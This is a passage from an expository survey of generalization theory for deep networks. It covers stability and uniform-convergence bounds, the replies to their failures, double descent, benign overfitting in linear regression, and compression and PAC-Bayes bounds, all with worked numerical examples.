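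Suppose first that the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, as it is for linear predictors with the usual smooth losses. If no step size exceeds 2/β, a step on an example that both samples share never moves the two runs further apart. A step on the differing example adds at most 2αL to their distance, where α is the step size, and each step picks that example with probability 1/n. After T steps, this gives

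ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 after one pass over the data, 0.2 after ten and 1 after fifty. If the loss also curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least μ, for example because of a penalty on large weights, the runs move back toward each other and the bound becomes 2L²/(μn), however long training lasts. This version requires a constant step size of at most 1/β and weights confined to a bounded region.

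The loss of a deep network is not convex. A step on a shared example can then increase the distance between the runs by a factor of up to 1 + αβ, and over many steps these factors multiply. Hardt and colleagues get around this by noting that training usually takes many steps before it reaches the differing example, and until then the runs are identical. If the steps have become small by that time, the runs cannot separate much. The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes that never increase and are at most c/t at step t. It then gives

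ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1)] × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)).

For L, β and c all equal to 1, the bound after 100 passes over 50,000 examples is only about 0.13, but the steps have to shrink very fast. Over the five million steps, their sizes add up to about 16, the same as 1,600 steps of constant size 0.01, or a thirtieth of one pass. The bound is also sensitive to β. If β is 10, the bound is already 0.44 after one pass and exceeds 1 after three.

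Some common techniques improve the bound. Weight decay reduces the effective β, while dropout and clipping (limiting the size of each gradient) reduce the effective L. But the conditions do not involve the labels, so the random-label argument still applies, and the bound must be nearly vacuous for any training run long enough to fit random labels. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) concerns a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

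### More data, larger bounds

A bound should fall as the sample grows, because the true error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked this on MNIST. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on samples of different sizes n, one image at a time, until 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

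The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The distance between the trained weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, the spectral-norm bound and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error to about 30 per cent of its former value and makes the bounds more than six times as large. Even bounds based on parameter counting shrink with more data, falling as 1/√n.

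Choosing a larger margin in the formula did not fix the problem. Measuring the weights from a better reference point than their starting values would not fix it either, because networks trained from the same start on two independent samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter considered whether the scores have sharp bumps around the training examples, which would distort the margins without affecting the decision boundary. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that they found no strong evidence for this and turned to uniform convergence itself as the likely cause.

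### A good classifier that fails on a possible sample

To test that suspicion, Nagarajan and Kolter built a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Every input has two parts. The first is a signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is random noise in D dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 32/D in each dimension, so its squared length is close to 32.

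The classifier is linear and starts with all weights at zero. For each example, training adds y times the input to the weights. The signal weights become 2nu, since every example moves them in the same direction. The noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000. The classifier is right on an example when its score multiplied by the correct label is positive. That number has two parts:

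| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training sample | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| From the training sample, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets about one in 30,000 new examples wrong, because an error requires the noise part to be at least four standard deviations below its average. It makes no mistakes on the training sample. But reversing the noise in all 1,000 training examples, while keeping their signals and labels the same, makes the classifier mislabel every one.

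The reversed sample has the same probability as the original, because noise from a bell curve centred on zero is equally likely to point in either direction. Uniform convergence therefore cannot give a useful bound here, since it requires training error to be close to risk for all the classifiers in a class on the same sample. A defender of the approach may shrink the class as far as possible, by discarding a quarter of all samples and keeping only the classifiers that training produces from the rest. The reversals of the discarded samples make up at most another quarter, so at least half of all samples remain together with their reversals. Almost all of these yield a classifier with a tiny risk but an error of 100 per cent on the reversed sample. Any bound that covers both the classifier and the reversed sample is close to 1.

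The ordinary margin bound fails here too. The weight vector has norm 6√n, the inputs have norm about 5.7 and the margins are about 36, so the main term is 1.9 for every n. The weight vector's norm grows with the sample size, as it did in the MNIST experiment.

A second example uses a real training run. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each point is labelled by its sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points have the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them, even with some 60,000 training points. Its boundary runs between the spheres in most places,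 but near each training point it bulges across the gap. These bulges take up so little room that fresh points almost never land in them.

### What the theorem rules out

A two-sided uniform-convergence bound limits the difference between risk and training error in both directions. For the linear problem, with D sufficiently large compared with n, the theorem shows that every such bound that holds with probability at least 3/4 is at least 1 − ε, even if its class contains only classifiers that training produces and all of them have a risk below ε. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the conclusion to bounds with a separate value for each classifier and to PAC-Bayes bounds on the trained classifier itself.

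The theorem does not cover one-sided bounds or stability arguments. Training with explicit regularization might restore uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds on a compressed or randomized version of a network may work because the modification removes the equivalent of the noise weights. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks behave like these examples, with a simple overall boundary and many microscopic irregularities. LawrenceC's verdict of "genuinely damning" therefore fits the constructed problems better than it fits networks trained on photographs, for which the evidence is the growth of the bounds on MNIST.

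### Three replies

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that in the example a good classifier looks bad on a peculiar sample, whereas guaranteeing good predictions only requires showing that bad classifiers seldom look good. They conclude that the example shows how hard it is to prove that a method predicts poorly.

The objection is logically correct. In the linear problem, all the remaining classifiers have a risk below ε, so risk minus training error can't exceed ε for any of them on any sample. But we know this only because we calculated the risks first, and we were supposed to learn about them from the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated the objection and replied that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions and are hard to make purely one-sided.

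Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided tool but apply it to a different predictor. Let f be the trained predictor and g a *surrogate*, a similar predictor that follows the training data less closely. On average over samples,

R(f) − R_S(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R_S(g)] + [R_S(g) − R_S(f)].

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle bracket. In the linear problem above, a natural surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has few parameters and classifies every training example correctly, and a direct calculation shows that its risk is almost the same as the original's.

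Their own example makes the trade-off measurable. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learning rule mislabels an input only if it is the exact opposite of a training example, with every bit flipped, and is not itself in the training sample. With strings of 100 bits, such inputs are so rare that the risk is practically zero, but the rule fails on the sample of opposites, which is as likely to be drawn as the original sample. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training example and replaces them with random bits each time it makes a prediction. With 50,000 examples, discarding 30 of the 100 bits brings the bound on the gap below 0.1 percentage points.

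Negrea and colleagues also treat least-norm regression, using a surrogate trained on noiseless labels. They corrected that result after Alexander Tsigler found an error, and it now needs somewhat stronger conditions. In all these cases, knowing the distribution makes it possible to construct the surrogate and bound the other two brackets. For a network trained on photographs, somebody would have to find a surrogate and show that its risk is close to the network's, which may be as hard as the original problem.

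The third reply narrows the set of predictors in a different way. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only predictors that fit the observed sample exactly. A predictor that fails on the reversed sample is then no longer a counterexample, because it drops out of the comparison whenever that sample is the observed one. They study linear regression with squared error and bell-curve data. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits all n examples has

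risk ≤ (1 + a small term) × B² × (average squared length of an input) / n.

A growing norm does no harm here. If the inputs vary slightly in very many directions, fitting noise of variance σ² requires a weight vector of length about σ√(n / average squared length). Substituting this length for B gives a risk of σ², the lowest any predictor can achieve. A bound with an extra factor of 2 would allow a risk of 2σ², so it would not show that the predictor approaches the best possible one.

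This is a success for uniform convergence on a problem with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. The result holds for Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for other data, although they know of no reason why it should fail.

### Bounds that look only at the predictor

Bartlett and Long also prove a negative result about bounds on the *excess risk*, the risk minus the best achievable risk. It covers any bound, however it is proved, that depends only on the learned predictor, the sample size n and δ. The bound must hold for a broad set of distributions and must not get much worse with a little more data. For least-norm linear regression, they show that every such bound is sometimes useless. For most sample sizes, there is a well-behaved distribution on which the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, yet the bound exceeds a fixed constant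 at least half of the time.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution. The predictor memorizes the noise at its training inputs, but this does little harm because no new input repeats an old one. In the second, inputs come from a finite list only a few times longer than the sample, so many new inputs are repeats. At an input that appeared once in training, the predictor returns the noisy training label, and its expected squared error there is twice the minimum. Bartlett and Long adjust the noise in the first situation so that the learned predictor has exactly the same probability distribution in both. A bound that depends only on the predictor must be large in the second situation, so it is also large in the first, even though memorizing the noise does little harm there.

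Koehler and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their theorem. The excluded bounds cannot use the training error or the noise level, whereas their bound relies on the training error being zero. Their bound also limits the gap instead of the excess risk.

### Measures tested on thousands of networks

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly by their generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures by this weaker standard. Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, used all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and batch size. They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, since otherwise the loss alone would help to predict the gap. Including repetitions and a second image dataset, they trained over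 10,000 networks.

Their score is a rank correlation. It is 1 if a measure puts all pairs of networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if there is no relation. They also calculated it for networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results, to reduce the influence of accidental correlations.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
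|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap with a random error of about two percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

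The *path norm* combines the products of the weights along all routes through the network. *Sharpness* is the largest increase in training error that a small change to the weights can cause.

A correlation of −0.54 means that the spectral-norm bound puts about 77 per cent of pairs of networks in the wrong order. In 2017, the same kind of measure separated networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Those two groups differ far more than two good designs differ from each other, so telling them apart is weak evidence that a measure can rank good designs. For a similar reason, Jiang and colleagues warn against evaluating measures on networks trained with different shares of random labels.

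Sharpness did best, ordering about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. An average can hide failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction within the range it is supposed to cover. Using 24 of the measures, they made 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in a single setting, discarding differences small enough to be due to chance.

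Each of the 24 measures had at least one change of setting for which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but a few norm-based measures sometimes rose as the training set grew, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found. The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed for most changes in it. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Changes in width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

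Dziugaite and colleagues found the failures over depth too common to dismiss as isolated cases, although on images of house numbers alone, some measures were reliable for about 90 per cent of the changes. A single failure among many settings would have been a harsh reason to reject a measure. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) later argued more generally against relying on such measures.

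### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that when a model has more parameters than training examples, no bound calculated from the training sample and the learned predictor can be close to the true risk for all learning methods and all distributions.

For example, suppose there are a million equally likely points, each given one of two labels by a coin toss, and a class of predictors that can produce every labelling. Two learning methods use a sample of 50,000 examples. The first fits the sample and chooses all the other labels by coin toss, so its risk is about 48 per cent. The second has a built-in preference for one labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its risk is zero. In both cases, an observer sees a random-looking labelling and 50,000 examples that agree with it. The observer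 cannot tell which method was used, so no formula based only on the sample and the predictor can be close to the risk in both cases.

A bound that also uses the learning method, as stability bounds do, could distinguish these two. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a method predicts well on certain distributions, no such bound for that method can be tight on all distributions. Deep networks predict well on photographs, so a bound that is tight for them on photographs would have to be loose on some other data. To find one, a theorist must identify a property of the photograph data that is missing from the data with coin-tossed labels.

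## Perfect fit to noisy data and good prediction

For linear regression, theorists have identified a property that determines when a predictor fitting noisy data exactly will still predict almost as well as possible. Textbooks long treated an exact fit to noisy data as a mistake. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

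### Overparameterization, interpolation and overfitting

A model is *overparameterized* if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. *Interpolation* means the trained predictor fits every training label exactly, including the noise. Neither implies the other. A linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples does not interpolate if a penalty keeps the weights small. The single-parameter sine waves, however, can fit any labels on suitably placed points.

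*Overfitting* has no single definition. According to *What is overfitting?* (2021), the most widely accepted one is a large difference between the training error and either the test error or the best achievable error. Comparing test error with training error can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with the best achievable error. In the earlier example with a tenth of all labels flipped, the nearest-neighbour rule has a generalization gap of 18 points but is only 8 points worse than the best possible rule. Even an interpolating predictor that matched the best rule would have a gap of 10 points. Since an interpolating predictor can't have a small gap when labels are noisy, it is more useful to measure how far its risk exceeds the lowest achievable value. Theorists call interpolation *benign overfitting*, or harmless interpolation, when this excess risk is close to zero.

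### Bias and variance

The textbook warning rests on a formula for squared error. Suppose the label of an input x is f\*(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f_S be the predictor trained on sample S, and let f̄(x) be its average prediction at x over all samples of the same size. Then

average of (y − f_S(x))² = σ² + (f̄(x) − f\*(x))² + average of (f_S(x) − f̄(x))².

The second term is the squared *bias*, and the third is the *variance*. If the right value is 10, and half of all samples lead to a prediction of 11 and the other half to 13, the average prediction is 12, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. The formula follows from writing y − f_S(x) as the sum of the noise, the bias and the deviation of f_S from its average, then squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because the noise and the deviation both have mean zero and are independent.

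Courses usually go beyond the formula and teach that flexibility lowers bias and raises variance, so that test error first falls and then rises. EPFL's course page *error decomposition* is an example. Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, objects that one term need not grow when the other shrinks, and that both could even be zero. One can order models so that bias falls and variance rises, but that depends on which models one chooses and how one measures their complexity.

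Averaging gives a simple counterexample to the trade-off. If ten predictors of equal size have the same bias and variance, and their deviations are uncorrelated, their average has ten times as many parameters, the same bias and a tenth of the variance. In practice the ten usually share training data, so their deviations are correlated and the gain is smaller. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) found that bias and variance both fell as they widened the layers of overparameterized networks. Recht is right about the formula, but the classroom rule still describes some families of models well, such as unpenalized polynomials of rising degree fitted to twenty points.

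### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained predictors on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each predictor was a weighted sum of random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen functions of the image, so training only set the weights. As they added features, the test error fell and then rose, as textbook theory predicts. At 10,000 features, one for each example, the predictor fitted the training data exactly and performed very poorly on new digits. With more features, many weight vectors fitted the data exactly, and the researchers chose the one with the smallest norm. The test error then fell a second time, to below its earlier minimum. They called this curve *double descent*. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and declined afterwards.

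They found the same shape for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for networks with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 images of digits. A network with ten outputs needs about ten parameters per example to fit all the examples, so test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the peak to an experiment that Vallet and colleagues published in a physics journal in 1989, in which they varied the number of examples instead of the number of features. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, for certain very large linear models, the error falls immediately on either side of the point where the numbers of examples and features are equal. In 2000 Duin plotted curves for real data that look much like the modern ones. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the phenomenon attracted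 little attention because regularization and early stopping hide the peak. The peak also depends on the method, since linear support vector machines had none in some of the early studies.

### A regression with 100 examples

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the whole curve. Suppose each input has p features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of all the features plus noise of variance σ². The squared length of the true weight vector, r², measures the strength of the signal because it equals the variance that the features contribute to the labels.

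Least squares with n examples has one solution when there are fewer than n features and infinitely many when there are more. In the second case every solution fits the data exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the norm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only the least-norm solution is a combination of those inputs.

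Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact risk. In this setting the excess risk is the sum of two terms:

- The variance is σ² × p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2, and σ² × n/(p − n − 1) if p ≥ n + 2. In between it is infinite.
- The squared bias is zero for p ≤ n − 2, and r² × (1 − n/p) for p ≥ n + 2.

For 100 examples the values are as follows. The last column assumes a signal five times as strong as the noise.

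| Features | Variance, in units of σ² | Squared bias, as a share of the signal | Excess risk, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% | 11.6 |
| 180 | 1.27 | 44% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 4.6 |
| None: always predict zero | 0 | 100% | 5.0 |

When the number of features is near 100, some combinations of features hardly vary within the sample, and the fit needs enormous weights on them to reproduce the noise. A single training example with 1,000 features shows what happens far beyond the peak. The least-norm weight vector points in the direction of that one input. If noise makes the label too high by 1, the prediction at that input is also too high by 1, but the noise typically shifts the prediction at a new input by only about 0.03, because two random directions among 1,000 are nearly perpendicular. The noise therefore adds little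 error at new inputs, but the fit also misses most of the signal, because one example gives information about only one direction and the fit has zero weight in the other 999. With 100 examples, the fit captures on average only a tenth of the signal.

Falling variance is therefore not enough to make interpolation harmless. The fit with 1,000 features has a tiny variance but is hardly better than always predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues show that if the signal is no stronger than the noise, interpolation in this setting is always worse than predicting zero. More data can also make predictions worse. With 110 features and the stronger signal, going from 50 to 100 examples raises the excess risk from 3.6 to 11.6.

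The 90 per cent bias also illustrates the difference between bias and approximation error, which *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) explains. The class of linear predictors contains the true predictor, so the approximation error is zero, but the bias is large.

In the table, the model includes every feature, and all of them matter. The second descent can go lower than the first when a smaller model would leave out relevant features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 100 features, 40 examples, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If someone adds features in random order, the best choice is to use all 100. The risk, including noise, is then 0.67, compared with 1.04 for using none, and using fewer than 40 is never better than using none. If the squared weights instead fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and someone adds the most important features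 first, the best choice by the same formula is 14 features, with a risk of 0.12. Very large models are thus a good choice when many features are useful and nobody knows which ones matter most.

The exact fit itself does not improve prediction either. Hastie and colleagues compare the least-norm fit with *ridge regression*, which penalizes the squared norm of the weights and so does not fit the data exactly. When the features are independent and equally strong, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty has a lower risk than the least-norm fit at every ratio of features to examples.

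### Where noise does no harm

When the data vary equally in all directions, least-norm regression cannot treat the signal differently from the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that interpolation is harmless when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and a great many low-variance ones absorb the noise.

Suppose inputs have variance 1 in each of five directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 100,000 others. The label depends only on the first five directions and noise, and there are 1,000 examples.

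1. The weak part of an input has a squared length of about 10, which is 100,000 × 0.0001. The weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of typically 0.03.
2. To fit an error of size e in one label, the least-norm solution adds about e/10 times the weak part of that input to the weights. This changes the prediction by e at that input but by only about 0.003e at any other.
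3. At a new input, the 1,000 small contributions have random signs and largely cancel. Together they add a squared error of about 0.01σ².
4. Estimating the five strong weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds about 5/1,000 of σ², or 0.005σ².
5. The weak directions could fit part of the signal too, but the strong ones do so with much smaller weights. The strong weights come out only about 1 per cent too small.

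The predictor reproduces every noisy label exactly, yet noise raises its risk by only about 1.5 per cent of σ². Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier had the same structure, with one signal direction and many noise weights that mattered only near the training examples.

In general, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs in the different directions. The number of strong directions, k, is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n × λ_(k+1). If k is small enough compared with n, the average excess risk from noise lies between constant multiples of

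σ² × (k/n + n/R), where R = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares).

R is an effective number of weak directions, and it equals their actual number when they are all equally weak. Harmless interpolation requires k to be much smaller than n and R to be much larger than n. To preserve the signal, the total variance across all directions, divided by the largest variance in any one direction, must also be small compared with n.

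Changing the number or variance of the weak directions can easily break these conditions in the example. With only 2,000 weak directions, noise would add about σ² to the risk, as much as the unavoidable error. With 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the strong weights would come out at about half their proper size.

How common such data are depends on the number of dimensions. If there are infinitely many dimensions and the variances stay fixed as the sample grows, very few patterns of variances qualify. Among variances that decline like 1/(kᵃ (ln k)ᵇ), only those with a = 1 and b > 1 do, so even 1/k² falls too fast. If the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample, many more patterns qualify. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case.

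The theorem also assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, interpolation is generally not harmless, even when the variances are ideal, because the least-norm fit usually converges to a predictor other than the best linear one.

### Do the textbooks have to change?

Recht counts the warnings against interpolation and high capacity among the "terrible advice" still common in popular textbooks. Both warnings are false as universal rules, and the five-direction example alone refutes the first. But neither is a theorem of statistical learning theory, whose bounds are only upper limits on risk. The results on interpolation therefore contradict a rule of thumb that people drew from the theory, but not its theorems.

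Wilson opens with the slogan "The textbooks must be re-written!" and replies that they would not need rewriting if their writers had paid attention to what was already known. The main example is a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … of high order, trained to minimize

(misfit to the data) + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x, but 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. When the data lie on a straight line, many high-order polynomials pass through all the points, but the penalty favours the line. If the data are pure noise and the misfit has enough weight in the sum, the same model fits them with its high-order terms. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of order 15 with ordinary polynomials of orders 2 and 15, on three problems and with varying amounts of data. The penalized one did at least as well as both in every comparison.

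This example shows that learning from a class rich enough to fit noise can still give good predictions if the training method favors simple functions in the class, which is also the idea behind structural risk minimization. However, Wilson chose this preference by hand, and it suits problems where low-order terms matter most. The example does not show that training gives deep networks a similar preference, or what that preference would be.

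Another defence of the textbooks concerns the horizontal axis of the double-descent curve. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar repeated the experiments of Belkin, Hsu and colleagues on trees, boosting and linear regression. The tree experiment increases the parameter count first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once that tree cannot grow further, by averaging in more trees. The second descent starts exactly at this switch, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

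Linear regression has a similar hidden switch between two ways of adding parameters. Once there are more features than training examples (n), the least-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features. The number of fitted dimensions therefore stops growing, and extra features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues produced error curves with several peaks by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters.

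They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The effective number is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over new inputs. It is n/k for a rule that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours. The double-descent curves folded back into the traditional U shape when plotted against this number.

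In the regression with 100 examples, the effective number is 100 times the variance column of the table. It is about 102 for 50 features, 1,000 for 90, 1,111 for 110 and only 11 for 1,000. By this measure the largest model is the simplest, and it has low variance and high bias, as textbooks describe for a simple model. The drawback is that the measure is only a rescaled variance, so it is unsurprising that risk rises when it gets very large. It is still useful because it can be calculated without the labels of the new inputs. However, it restores the textbook curve only by replacing the parameter count as the measure of complexity.

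### From linear models to deep networks

Experiments have confirmed these phenomena in deep networks. Networks can fit partly random labels exactly and still predict reasonably well, though this is a much weaker result than the near-optimal risk in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Wilson shows double descent in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, as its layers get wider. Network error can also peak as the training set grows, when the number of examples is similar to the number of parameters. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli and Sagun, 2020) traces this peak, in a simplified network with random features, to extreme sensitivity to label noise and to the random starting weights. The peak persists without any noise, but regularization can suppress it. A similar peak can occur during a single training run. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021)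 describes earlier experiments in which test error peaked around the time training error approached zero, then fell with further training.

The exact risk formula and the conditions for harmless interpolation are results about linear regression, and they apply to networks only through an approximation. If a network is extremely wide, training may change each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights, and gradient descent then approaches a least-norm solution. Even then, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not apply directly, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, and the features of such a network are not built that way. Bartlett and colleagues call the extension to deep networks an important open problem. Hastie and colleagues note a more basic limitation, that their features are fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary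 network learns its features during training. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still describes the theory as far less developed beyond linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

Curth and colleagues also leave the question open for deep networks. One candidate for a deep network's effective number of parameters is *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights sharply raises the training loss. In Wilson's ResNet-18, effective dimensionality rises up to the point of interpolation and then falls along with the test loss. Curth and colleagues object that a measure of this kind does not fall in linear regression once there are more features than examples, although Wilson gives a linear example in which it does.

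Many language models are not overparameterized, as Wilson notes, so the second descent does not obviously explain their success. Wilson's preferred measure of simplicity, how far one can compress the trained model, applies to these models too.

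## Bounds that weigh predictors by a prior or by compressed size

The finite-class bound has the same term, ln|F|, for every predictor, so the bound for a network with a million parameters depends on how many networks training might have returned. A small change to the proof makes this term far smaller for some predictors than for others. This change led to the first informative bounds for deep networks, and Wilson's claim that old theory already explains deep learning depends on it.

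### Sharing out the failure probability

The finite-class proof gives each predictor an equal share, δ/|F|, of the permitted failure probability δ. We can instead give each predictor h a share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) are chosen before seeing the sample and add up to at most 1. These weights are called the *prior*. The class can now be infinite, as long as it is *countable*, meaning that its members can be listed one after another, as all possible computer files can.

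Allow the bound for h to fail with probability δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of h exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives each predictor its own margin. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the *countable-class bound*. With 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.6 percentage points for a predictor with weight 1/2, 1.3 points for a weight of one in a million and 8.3 points for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Structural risk minimization assigns weights in the same way, but to whole classes instead of single predictors.

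The proof requires only that the prior's weights add up to at most 1 and that they be chosen without using the sample. It does not assume that predictors with larger weights are more likely to be good. If someone puts nearly all the weight on predictors that label every photograph a ship, those predictors get a tight bound on their high error rate, while a good network gets a tiny weight and a loose bound. A poor prior therefore leaves the guarantee valid but less informative, whereas a Bayesian posterior based on the same prior could be badly misleading.

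### From file length to a prior

Any fixed way of writing predictors as computer files supplies a prior. Suppose first that no complete file is the beginning of another. If someone tosses a coin until the tosses spell out a complete file, the chance of getting a particular file of C bits is 2^(−C). These chances add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. Ordinary files lack this property, and Wilson allows for that with a small extra term:

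ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

Ideally, C would be the predictor's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, but the size of any file that encodes the predictor gives an upper limit on it, which is enough for a valid bound.

Take a network that someone has compressed to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, after training on 50,000 examples. The file length contributes 8,000 × 0.693, or 5,545, the extra term 18 and the confidence level 3. The gap is therefore at most √(5,566 / 100,000), or about 24 percentage points. Other sizes give the following limits:

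| File size | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 7.6 |
| 1,000 bytes | 24 |
| 10,000 bytes | 74 |
| 18,000 bytes | 100 |
| 6.6 million bytes (the small Inception network, uncompressed) | 1,900 |

The bound is tighter for a network that makes no mistakes on the training data. A predictor with risk above ε labels all n training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives a bound of 10.5 per cent on the risk of the 1,000-byte network.

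File size also passes the random-label test that the VC dimension fails. Recording 50,000 random labels of ten kinds takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per label, which is about 20,800 bytes in total. A network that reproduces those labels from the photographs contains the same information, so its file is almost never smaller than this, and the bound is already vacuous at 18,000 bytes. Even the tighter bound for perfect fits is at least 90 per cent, and such a network's error on new photographs is 90 per cent.

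### Averaging over many predictors

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea to randomized predictors. For each new input, a randomized predictor draws one member of the class from a distribution Q and uses its answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions Q satisfy

average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

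Since this holds for every Q at once, Q may depend on the data. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over predictors h drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the countable-class bound. Spreading Q over several predictors can make the divergence smaller. Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values with equal prior probability, and 64 of them work equally well. Specifying one value takes 10 bits, but a Q uniform over the 64 good values has a divergence of 4 bits.

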